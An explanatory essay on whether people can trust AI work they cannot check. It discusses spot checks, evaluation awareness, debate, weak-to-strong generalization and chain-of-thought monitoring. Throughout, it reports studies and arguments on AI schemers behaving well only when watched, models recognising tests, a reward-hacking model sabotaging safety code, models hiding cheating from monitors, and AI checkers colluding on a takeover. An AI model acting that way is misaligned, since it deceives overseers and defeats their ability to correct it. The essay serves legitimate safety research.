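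Testing can't easily reveal how often very reliable systems fail together. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing will probably show no shared failures. Engineers who took this result as proof that the versions fail independently could overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more shared errors than human research, because copies of one AI have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from the same data and rewards. Their human reviewers may share blind spots too. The paper gives the example of ten AI-written papers, each with evidence that the next AI is not secretly working against its developers and each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely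 on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong and invalidates them all, that chance is at least 5%. People who treated the errors as independent would be far too confident in the combined evidence, even if each paper honestly stated its own uncertainty.

People can find some of these connections by looking for shared methods, but others may be hidden. New ones can also appear suddenly. For instance, many papers might assume that an AI cannot manipulate its own training. If the next AI learns to do this, all those papers fail at once.

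The number of copies also affects how much harm a shared error does. People can probably find and repair 3,000 unrelated mistakes that an AI makes over a year, but they may not have time to respond if the same news event causes 3,000 copies to make the same mistake in one afternoon. A random sample of outputs from an ordinary week would not reveal this mistake, because the event that causes it would not have happened yet.

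### An AI that behaves well when people check

A misaligned AI may also behave well only when it expects people to check. Consider two hypotheses: the AI is honest, or it is a schemer that produces good work whenever somebody might be looking and waits for a chance to do harm unobserved. Suppose an observer initially gives the schemer a probability of 10%. Both hypotheses predict that every check will be clean, so Bayes's rule gives

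P(schemer | clean checks) = (1 × 0.1)/(1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) = 0.1.

The observer should still believe there is a 10% chance that the AI is a schemer after a million clean checks, because evidence can favour one hypothesis over another only if the two predict different things.

The result is very different if the schemer is careless and misbehaves in 1% of the outputs that people check. It would then pass a thousand checks with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so a clean record would lower the observer's probability that the AI is such a schemer from 10% to about one in 200,000. A clean record is therefore strong evidence against a schemer that often misbehaves when checked, but very weak evidence against one that rarely does.

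People can keep an AI from preparing for spot checks by choosing which outputs to examine after it has finished its work. If they examine a random 1% of outputs and the AI needs 300 separate acts of sabotage to succeed, they have a 95% chance of examining at least one of them. If it needs only one act, the chance is 1%. Spot checks are therefore much better at preventing gradual theft or slow sabotage than a single decisive attack. They also need to happen before the output does harm.

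This protection is weaker if the AI can tell tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models. Each model read 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether its main purpose was to get something done or to evaluate the AI. The answers gave each record a score for how test-like it seemed.

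The researchers then calculated how likely each model was to give a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Each company's newest model did best. The figure rose from 0.76 to 0.89 across Anthropic's models, from 0.78 to 0.83 across OpenAI's, and from 0.76 to 0.87 across Google's.

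These figures may overstate what models notice during their work, because the researchers asked the models directly. They could also understate it if a model hid its ability, which nobody has ruled out. The records of real use came from public collections, and a company's customers may use models differently.

Some models also mention, without being asked, that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. These figures are a minimum for how often it recognised a test, since a model may do so without mentioning it.

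A trustworthy AI might recognise every test and behave no differently. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the activity inside a model that represents its awareness of being tested, and the model's behaviour in safety tests changed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that versions of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned more about how they were being graded as training went on. It was rare for them to recognise a test of their preferences and then go against what the grader supposedly wanted. GPT-5.5 did this markedly more often, but only when the researchers put the information about the grader in the user's message.

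One possible remedy is to make tests from real use. Researchers at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the AI's last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues tried this and found that, even when they replaced nine messages, the original AI's style still affected whether models took the conversation for a test.

None of these models can recognise tests perfectly, so a schemer with similar abilities would risk being caught whenever it acted. It could reduce this risk by acting only when almost certain that the situation was real, which would prevent most of the harm it might do in ordinary work. But some situations may be almost impossible to fake convincingly, such as control of a national power grid.

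### Trust in a reliable process

Scientists have long relied on computer simulations that nobody can follow step by step. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended this practice in 2018, calling their view computational reliabilism. They argue that people can be justified in believing a simulation's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four grounds for thinking a process reliable: tests of the program against its mathematics and against measurements, agreement between different models, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

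Weather forecasting meets this standard well. Forecasters compare their predictions with the actual weather every day, so they soon have thousands of results. Tomorrow's weather is usually similar to weather they have forecast before, and the forecasting program calculates the same way whether or not anyone is checking it. Forecasters therefore have good reason to believe the program when it predicts rain, even if they cannot retrace its calculations. Biologists have similar reasons to trust AlphaFold on the kinds of protein for which they have already checked many predictions against experiments.

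Reliabilism is a good answer to the claim that people must understand an output before they can reasonably believe it, but somebody still has to show that the process is reliable. There are no earlier cases with known results for advice on controlling a superintelligence. Agreement between models is weak evidence if they all learned from similar data, and experts may not know enough to judge the advice. Durán and Formanek were also writing about simulations, which don't try to deceive anyone.

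Being right most of the time is also not good enough when even one failure is intolerable. A forecaster, by contrast, can be wrong one day in ten and still be very useful.

### Raising the stakes in small steps

People can also let an AI build a record gradually. They might first let it draft code that engineers review, then let it change unimportant programs on its own, and give it access to critical systems only after years of good results. Each decision to trust it further then relies on its record in work that was only slightly less risky. One reader of the MIRI list defended this approach against Yudkowsky, adding that each AI could help people supervise its successor before the successor had any power.

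Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours, but only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. Reaching 10,000 hours in small steps doesn't reduce the risk, because it takes about 24 steps of 10% each, and the chance of completing them all without a failure is still about 10%. Small steps help because the first failure will probably come while the stakes are still low, and people can then stop and learn from it.

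Learning from a failure works only if people notice it, survive it and correct its cause without adding a new one. Aircraft makers have often managed this by changing one part of a proven design and watching it in service. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this approach works less well for complicated products. Strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to a weaker part, and some large software programs reach a point where a fix is as likely to make them worse as better.

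A small step in training may produce a large change in ability. Another reader gave the example of an AI that learns to multiply. At first it may memorise answers for small numbers, and its range grows gradually. If it then discovers a general method, it can suddenly multiply much larger numbers. Nobody would have expected this from its record as a memoriser. Someone else pointed out that limiting the total change between two versions of an AI doesn't necessarily limit the danger, because the whole change could affect one critical decision.

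Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people decide whether the next is safe. The gap between generations is meant to be small enough to keep this task manageable. If each decision had a 2% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous AI, the chance of at least one such mistake over 20 generations would be about 33%. A wrongly approved AI might do catastrophic harm before anyone found the mistake, or it might help assess its own successor.

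Competition may also prevent people from going slowly. Another objection to the reader's proposal was that a careful developer would need some way to stop a careless one from building a dangerous AI six months later. The reader suggested using the early, weaker systems to do safety research and help set up regulators and monitoring. This would help only if such systems could do enough before the careless developer finished, and Yudkowsky doubts that any AI weak enough to be safe could do that much.

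At some point the AI would be able to seize power if it chose to. Until then, any attempt would have failed, so an honest AI and a patient schemer would have the same record. Soares's objection to precedent is also strongest here. A gradual approach can make the step to this point smaller by leaving other safeguards in place, such as other AI systems that would resist an attempt. But people who take that step need a reason for confidence besides the AI's good behaviour so far.

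## Can AI systems check other AI systems' work for people?

People who cannot judge an AI's work can ask another AI for help. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight because they hope the help will improve along with the systems people need to supervise. Jan Leike's 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives the example of a model that points out bugs in another model's code. If the reviewing model names an input that produces a wrong result, a person can run the program on that input and confirm the bug without trusting either model.

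### Critique

The simplest method, critique, has three steps.

1. One model produces an output, such as a program or a summary of an article.
2. A second model lists possible flaws and says where each one is.
3. A person checks the listed flaws and decides whether to accept the output.

Leike and his colleagues tried this on summaries written by an AI, summaries written by people, and summaries into which people had deliberately put a subtle flaw. Readers who saw an AI's criticisms found more flaws in all three kinds, though Leike described the effect as still fairly subtle.

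He also recommends a way to measure such help on tasks that people can't judge alone. Researchers take a real answer, damage it, and show each judge either the original or the damaged version, with or without an AI assistant. They don't need a complete answer key because they know which version they damaged. One weakness is that an assistant may recognise signs of tampering instead of finding the flaw.

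Leike wants to repeat the method in levels. The first level contains tasks that people can judge alone. The second contains tasks that people can judge with an assistant trained only on first-level tasks. Judging a whole code base belongs to the second level if people can confirm each reported bug themselves. But some bugs take a complicated test case to demonstrate, and people may need another assistant to check it for mistakes.

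He thinks second-level help would benefit alignment research a lot, because it would remove any flaw that people could confirm once an assistant had pointed it out. But it is hard to know when to trust the assistant. A model may be better than its developers at telling which level a task is on, and it could behave well on tasks the developers can judge but differently on harder ones.

### Proposals that only look good

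In an online discussion about having AI do alignment research, one participant argued that people would approve far too many bad proposals. If 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would convince a human reviewer and only 2¹⁰⁰ of these are correct, a convincing document picked at random has less than a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of being correct. Training an AI to convince the reviewer doesn't improve these odds, so something else has to make it aim for the truth.

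Another participant replied that almost all possible convincing documents by human researchers would be wrong too, yet researchers do write good ones because they are trying to solve the problem, not picking documents at random. He expected fooling a reviewer to be easier than doing good work if the reviewer had little time, but he thought good work would quickly become the easier option if reviewers had enough time and help from well-informed critics.

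The reply answers the counting argument well, but it applies better to people than to AI. Readers of a human researcher's proposal usually assume that the researcher wanted it to work. That assumption may not hold for an AI trained on approval, as Wen's experiment suggested.

Another participant in the discussion thought it unlikely that people could reject every bad proposal by themselves. He distinguished this from the weaker claim that people with AI assistants are better at judging proposals than at writing them. They could reject many good proposals by mistake, because an AI can always write more, but they would have to avoid accepting a bad one.

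### Debate

In a debate, one AI looks for flaws and an opposing AI responds. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate with the example of a large change to a program.

1. One AI writes the change, and a second claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The first AI traces the function step by step to defend it.
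3. The second disputes a single step, which uses a library of ready-made code. The first cites the library's documentation.
4. The second answers that the version in use differs from the documentation.
5. A person looks up the version and decides who is right. The winner gets the reward.

The person has settled the dispute by checking one fact, without reading the rest of the change. If every claim rests on ten smaller claims, and this continues for six levels, there are a million basic facts at the bottom, but a debate leads to just one of them. If the original claim is false, an honest debater who always knows which smaller claim is false can follow the error down to a basic fact that the judge can check.

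Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. They proved that if the debaters are perfect and have unlimited computing power, a judge who can check only short arguments can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class that interactive proofs also cover. Unlike interactive proofs, debates can address questions in ordinary language, because a person's judgement replaces the formal check at the end.

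### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters do not have unlimited computing power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics problems in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Dishonest debaters used ambiguous words and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. The researchers fixed this with cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what has been said since. The judge can then see whether the copy contradicts the opponent.

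The researchers had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could make an argument with so many steps that both sides knew it was wrong somewhere but neither could say where.

RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a code-breaking challenge, is a simple example. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says that it is prime, splits the possible factors into two ranges, and claims that neither range contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one claim is false but can't tell which. If it picks a range, the dishonest debater splits that range in two and makes the same claims about each half. The honest debater would have to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row to reach the smaller factor.

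Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find. But people in their experiments built similar arguments about physics that looked much like honest ones. They started from the answer they had to defend, chose a supporting claim that had about an even chance of being true if the answer was wrong, and then defended that claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, they were either defending something true or had collected so many plausible false claims that almost anything followed.

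Honest arguments could be just as long and fragile. In one, the debaters had made around 30 claims before writing out even half of the argument, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to reach the right verdict. A judge who rejects every long argument whose steps nobody can fully check will also reject honest ones.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a debate only if the debaters could find any flaw in the argument by searching it themselves. They note that human experts are justifiably 90% confident of many more things than they could prove to a layperson in reasonable time. An AI may be in the same position, so it could be right and still be unable to win the debate.

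### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that nobody has to find the flaw. A prover AI defends an answer, and an estimator AI states probabilities.

1. The prover gives its answer and breaks it into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator says how likely each claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
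4. The prover breaks this claim into smaller ones, and they continue until a person can judge what remains. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of an error, and gains more for a bigger error.

Suppose the prover offers ten claims, and both sides can determine that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still give the argument as a whole no chance of being correct. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the 90% estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover does the same with that claim, the next error is at most one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by making an argument whose flaw it cannot locate.

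However, a dishonest estimator can also claim that one of the ten claims in a sound argument must be false. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong when each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong.

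For example, suppose someone concludes that most studies of a drug find that it works, because two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change this conclusion, so ρ is 4. By contrast, an argument that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100, and a 1% doubt about each step could overturn it.

Under these rules, an honest prover wins if it has a stable argument and knows the answers to all the smaller claims. A dishonest prover loses on average to an estimator with not much more computing power, even if the prover's argument is unstable. The method therefore deals with obfuscation by rejecting unstable arguments, including true ones. If an AI can defend a valuable design only with an unstable argument, people will have to do without it.

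"Not much more" computing power can still be a lot, because the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. As with spot checks, an AI that answered honestly except on one question in a million would lose very little reward.

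An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, so its main theorem did not hold. Three of the paper's current authors found and corrected the mistake, and the revised version appeared in July 2026. One reader admired the mathematics but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of how serious a problem obfuscated arguments are. The reader also wanted more experiments.

### Weaker checkers and stronger producers

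Early experiments with AI debaters were encouraging. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue over questions about a story that the judge had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Zachary Kenton and colleagues then tested AI judges on more kinds of task. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information and was a weaker model. The second situation is closer to people judging an AI that understands more than they do.

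Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how a checker's success depends on the gap in ability. They had language models play four games, in which a checker tried to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping. They rated the models with Elo scores, which chess players also use. If the opponent's score in a game is E_H and the checker's is E_G, the checker wins with probability

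1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A checker rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They fitted lines to the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an opponent whose general rating was 400 points above the checker's.

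| Game | The checker's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one secret killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would be right half the time in debate, so its large lead over the other figures is less impressive than it looks. A more hopeful result was that more capable models were better at judging debates but no better at winning them.

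These estimates already allow for supervision in stages, in which people use a trusted AI to check a slightly stronger one, then use that one to check the next. Every stage has to succeed, and smaller stages help only when checking is already easier than deceiving. Suppose a checker and an opponent of equal general ability are evenly matched, and people want to supervise an AI 400 points above their trusted one. A single stage succeeds 9% of the time. Two stages of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time. If the checker instead has a 400-point advantage at equal general ability, a single stage succeeds 50% of the time, and two stages both succeed 58% of the time.

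The games are much simpler than real oversight, and the models were only following instructions to deceive. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no better hidden than those of weaker models. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a human programmer.

### Mistakes that are harder to see

An AI system's errors can become harder to catch even when it isn't deceiving anyone. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-4o on 12 benchmarks, with 2,347 math problems, 1,196 general knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems. Each model solved the problems and marked solutions by all the models without seeing the right answers. When marking, it wrote out its reasoning and then answered "correct" or "incorrect".

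Markers recognised most correct solutions, whichever model wrote them, but they caught a much smaller share of strong models' mistakes than of weak models' mistakes. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models come from the same company, which might explain part of the difference, but nearly all the markers showed the same pattern.

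Zhou and colleagues made this comparison only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the strong models' mistakes were not simply mistakes on harder problems. They suggest that weak models often contradict themselves, which a marker can notice. A strong model that overlooks a case early tends to reason consistently from there, so its solution looks good.

This is direct evidence that usefulness and danger are linked. With the same checker, a more capable producer made errors that were harder to detect, although nobody had trained it to hide them. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and has the miss rates above. If a weak producer is wrong 50% of the time, only 24% of its accepted answers are wrong. If a strong producer is wrong 10% of the time, 8.4% of its accepted answers are still wrong. The strong producer's answers are safer to use, but almost all of that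 safety comes from its lower error rate rather than from the check.

Using a more capable model as the checker helps only in some cases. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving problems were also steadily better at checking solutions. On hard problems the improvement soon levelled off, partly because checkers seemed to compare a solution with their own answer, which was often wrong. When the solutions came from strong models, replacing a small checker with GPT-4o made little difference. All the problems had objective answers, and most of the models were far weaker than those of 2026, so the exact figures will not carry over to research proposals or biological designs.

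### Could the checker help the producer?

A capable checker might notice a flaw and keep quiet. In item 35 of the MIRI list, Yudkowsky imagines one AI designing a tiny machine and another checking it, both with secret goals of their own. The designer could hide a new superintelligence in the design, built to divide the universe between the two AIs. The checker would see this and approve the design without the two needing to exchange messages, while people would see nothing wrong.

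Developers who use debate try to prevent collusion between the AIs by making one side's reward the other side's loss. But this sets the AIs against each other only if the reward is what they care about. Suppose a checker values the reward for exposing a flaw at 1 and its share of a successful takeover at 1,000. It does better by keeping quiet if the takeover has more than a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding, assuming that the designer AI would give it the promised share and that it would lose only the reward if the takeover failed.

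Some people think the bargain between AIs would fail, a view that *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes and then rejects. They argue that misaligned AIs have no loyalty to one another, and that people act first, so they can choose conditions in which an AI gains more by betraying the other AI than by betraying humans. The usual answer is that very capable AIs could read each other's code or predict each other's reasoning, and so know whether the other would keep its promise. People could not join such a bargain, because they cannot read an AI's intentions that way.

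A reader of Yudkowsky's argument objected that a plot among twenty AIs collapses if any one of them reports it, and that developers would then stop using the others. This is a good reason to use many different checkers and reward any that reports a plot. The objection is less reassuring if all the AIs expect the plot to succeed. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes a related problem with proposals to have AIs check each other as the branches of the American government do. Even if the AIs treated one another fairly, they might still act together as an unchecked government over people.

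Yudkowsky accepts that developers could probably keep fairly weak AIs from cooperating, but he doubts that such AIs could do enough to prevent a disaster. One reply was that such AIs could help people design and build strong defences before more dangerous AIs exist.

Developers can test a checker by planting flaws, as in Leike's experiments. A checker that misses them is careless or dishonest. But if a colluding checker could tell planted flaws from real ones, it could report every planted flaw and hide a real one. Even an honest checker may be vulnerable to the same attacks or faults as the AI whose work it checks, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out about AI agents that monitor other agents.

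### Comparing isolated copies

Another proposal is to ask an AI the same question many times and compare the answers. One reader of the MIRI list imagined an AI as able as ten leading mathematicians working for twenty years. It writes an alignment textbook, then its developers erase its memory and ask for another, until they have ten. No copy knows what the others wrote, so if one planted a subtle error, the books would disagree unless all ten copies planted the same one.

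Identical copies do not choose their errors independently, because they can all work out which error would be most effective, just as two friends who lose each other in a city may both go to the main station. If each copy did choose independently among 1,000 possible errors, all ten would choose the same one about once in 10²⁷ attempts. Copies also share unintentional errors, for the reasons Bowkis and colleagues give. Developers can reduce both problems by using models from different companies, varying the question, or adding randomness that the AI cannot predict, though very capable models might still think alike.

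Isolation can fail too, as it did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Comparing answers from several copies of an AI works best when there is only one right answer. If ten copies calculate the strength of a bridge and one gets a different figure, engineers can check where its calculation differs from the others. But ten sound designs for Soares's protein factory could use ten different DNA sequences, so a difference between them would not mean that any was dangerous. The biologists would have to work out what each difference does, and they asked for several designs because they could not work out what a single design does.

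## Can knowledge of the producer replace a check of the product?

The biologists in Soares's example would be in a familiar position. Most patients can't check a diagnosis, and most drivers can't check an engineer's calculations before crossing a bridge. They rely instead on what they know about the doctor or the engineer. If people could know an AI that well, they might not need to check its work.

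### Relying on experts

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that it can be rational to rely on someone whose evidence you cannot check. Suppose a cancer researcher has evidence that a drug doesn't work, and her neighbour has good reasons to believe that she has it. He then has a good reason to believe that the drug doesn't work, even if he has never seen her data and could not understand it. His reasons are about her, namely that she has done the necessary research and is telling him the truth. Hardwig thinks that someone who insisted on judging everything for himself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

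Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics article with 99 authors, who together examined more than two million photographs to find and measure 47 events. Nobody could have done the experiment alone, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number.

But Hardwig says a chain of trust must end with somebody who has the evidence. Among the 99 physicists, that person was a colleague whose work other physicists could test. Hardwig therefore thinks bias and bad faith matter less among experts, who will detect them, than between an expert and a layperson, who has to accept what the expert says. If an AI knew more than every human expert, everyone would be a layperson, and the chain would end with the AI.

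### The evidence a novice can use

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He considers whether the novice can judge by the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and past records, and by whether other experts agree with them.

A novice usually can't judge two experts' arguments, but she may notice that only one of them has an answer to every objection, which is some evidence that this expert knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters can give them without knowing the subject well. They are an even weaker sign when they come from an AI like the one in Hackenburg's experiments, where listeners could barely tell whether the AI's claims were true.

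Credentials show that established experts think a newcomer has mastered their methods and facts. An AI can pass the same examinations as a doctor. But an examination tests only a small part of what doctors need to know, and examiners infer the rest from long experience with the people who pass. They have much less experience with AI systems, which may make mistakes that no medical graduate would make. And no one can set an examination on questions that human experts cannot answer.

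Agreement between advisers is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an AI would call a design safe with probability 0.9 if it were safe and 0.1 if it were not. Someone who was undecided should be 90% confident once the AI approves the design. If a second, equally reliable and independent AI agrees, her confidence should rise to about 99%. If the second AI is a copy that repeats the first, her confidence should stay at 90%. Goldman shows that a second opinion adds nothing if the second adviser is as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when it is right, even if the second agrees only 40% of the time.

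An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a finding that 38% of studies of new cancer drugs sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A patient can ask who pays her doctor. An AI isn't paid, and whatever goals it has come from training whose effects its developers only partly understand. But people know the developer's interests, which include selling the AI.

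Liability is a common reason for trust that Goldman's list omits. Carlsmith's earlier notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, give the example of a company that would face ruinous lawsuits if it lied about its solar cells. An AI has no money to lose, but its developer does and so has a reason to test the AI carefully. The developer may still not know about a flaw that the AI is hiding. The threat of a lawsuit is also no deterrent for disasters that would leave nobody able to sue.

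Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be a novice's best evidence, because questions that only experts can answer today may become easy later. An astronomer in 2000 could predict an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, and anyone there that day could see whether she was right. An AI can earn trust the same way, as AlphaFold has, though there are statistical limits on what a clean record proves. A record helps much less with advice that would leave no second chance if it failed, because nobody can wait to see whether the advice was right before deciding.

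### Judging the output and judging the process

Carlsmith calls an evaluation output-focused if it examines the product and process-focused if it examines whatever produced it. Reading a string theory textbook to see whether its claims hold up is output-focused, while looking at its authors' reputations and the publisher's review is process-focused. Two of Soares's grounds for confidence, understanding the AI's thinking and precedent, are process-focused.

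An inspector's report on a solar cell counts as output-focused if the inspector is independent of the manufacturer, even though the customer has to trust the inspector. If the manufacturer pays the inspector's staff, the customer is again trusting the manufacturer.

Most evaluations combine knowledge of the producer with a check of the product. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but only because she thinks Bob could not invent such a good story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, tests that are adequate for an ordinary company's solar cell might not be adequate for one that a superintelligence designed to pass them. Carlsmith's closest example to a purely output-focused check is multiplying two proposed factors to see whether they give the right number, which works no matter who supplied them.

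People who think they are checking only the product are often also trusting its producer. They assume, usually correctly, that nobody who could defeat the check has tried to.

### Does good behaviour carry over to tasks people cannot check?

Developers can learn about an AI by seeing how its behaviour carries over from one kind of task to another. Carlsmith imagines physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can check answers only at the first two. Developers train an AI on the first level and test it on the second. If it does well there, they have some reason to expect good answers on the third.

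*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published in 2023 by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, was an early test of a similar idea. A weak model stood in for the human supervisor. The researchers trained a strong model on the weak model's answers, including the mistakes, and compared it with one trained on correct answers. For example, if the weak model scored 60% and the strong model trained on correct answers scored 90%, a strong model that scored 75% after training on the weak model's answers had recovered half of that 30-point gap.

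On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers differed from the supervisor's. But ordinary training recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer. Of the tasks tested, that one is the closest to judging whether an AI's work is good.

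The experiment measured accuracy, not honesty. Burns and his co-authors also pointed out that a future AI might imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's, because it will have been trained on so much human writing. In 2024 Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones, which is encouraging for Carlsmith's physics example.

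Later work on behaviour was less reassuring. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat at programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. After learning to cheat, it also tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12% of trials. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversations but not in some tasks where it acted as an agent, so someone who had examined only its conversations would have trusted it too much. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the sabotage largely disappeared. Behaviour therefore carries over between tasks, but in ways that depend on details developers might not think to control.

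### The dispute over passing the buck

Josh Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* proposes that people eventually hand AI safety research over to AI systems. In the discussion below it, Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could get an AI they can justifiably trust to report good ones. He imagined a foundation that wants an AI to tell it when its forecasts about AI are wrong. The foundation's judges always give the prize to essays that say the danger is even smaller than they thought, so an AI trained on their verdicts would learn to reassure them.

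Clymer agreed that training an AI to say what people want to hear would fail. He instead described an AI that faithfully imitates an excellent researcher working for three months. Many copies of it would build and test an imitation of the same researcher working for six months, which would help build one that works for a year, and so on. Twelve doublings would give about a thousand years of work. Each imitation would have to judge only a small change, and if errors started to build up, the imitations would look for and correct them, as the real researcher would.

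One commenter objected that some work can't be divided this way because each step depends on the one before. The commenter also said that the organisation Ought had tried roughly this experiment without success. Clymer accepted that the scheme was inefficient and said he had meant it as an illustration. He expected developers to train the first AI mostly on tasks with known answers, add some training with scalable oversight, and let that AI build its successors in much the same way. The commenter replied that this again relied on good performance carrying over from checkable tasks to the uncheckable task of judging whether the next AI is safe.

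Clymer's answer depends on the first AI not pretending to be aligned. An AI might do its six-month tasks honestly while planning to betray people once it had the job of creating its successor. Clymer thinks preventing this is the main problem humans need to solve, and that they can make progress on it by experiment. Another commenter asked what developers should do when they detect such a plan, and shared Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that retraining would mainly teach the AI to hide the plan.

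A third person in the discussion suggested keeping the detector out of training. When it flags a model, developers would discard that model and train a new one by a different method. Suppose half of all training methods produce schemers, and the detector misses 10% of schemers and never flags an honest model. Among the models that pass, about 9% are schemers (0.05 out of 0.55). If 99% of methods produce schemers, about 91% of the models that pass are still schemers. Discarding models is therefore a good policy if honest AI is fairly easy to produce, and a poor one if it is very rare. Much of the participants' disagreement was over how rare it is, and they had no measurement of that.

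Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes how a handover to an imperfect AI might succeed. If that AI is honest, wise and capable enough to make its successors better in all these respects, later systems can correct its faults. The post recommends choosing an AI that is barely capable enough, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. If the handover starts well, its author tentatively gives the AIs more than a 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over outside dangers such as rival projects. But the post mostly assumes that developers have already ruled out scheming and other causes of misleading tests, which is the problem Yudkowsky was asking about.

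### Reading an AI's reasoning

Developers might rule out scheming by looking at how an AI reaches its answers. Carlsmith argues that if they could see that it was trying its hardest to do what they wanted, they would have strong evidence about its work even where they could not judge the work itself. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and he thinks this text is easier to study than what happens inside the network.

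A model's written reasoning can make its cheating much easier to detect. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, but only 60% when it could see just the model's actions. The cheating model had often written down its plan. When the researchers penalised it for doing so, it learned to cheat without mentioning its intention, as Yudkowsky and Soares had feared.

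Models may leave things out of their written reasoning even without such a penalty. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. The two results are compatible because a model can use a hint without writing anything down, but a complicated way of cheating probably takes planning that it has to do in writing. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence against elaborate plots than against simple biases.

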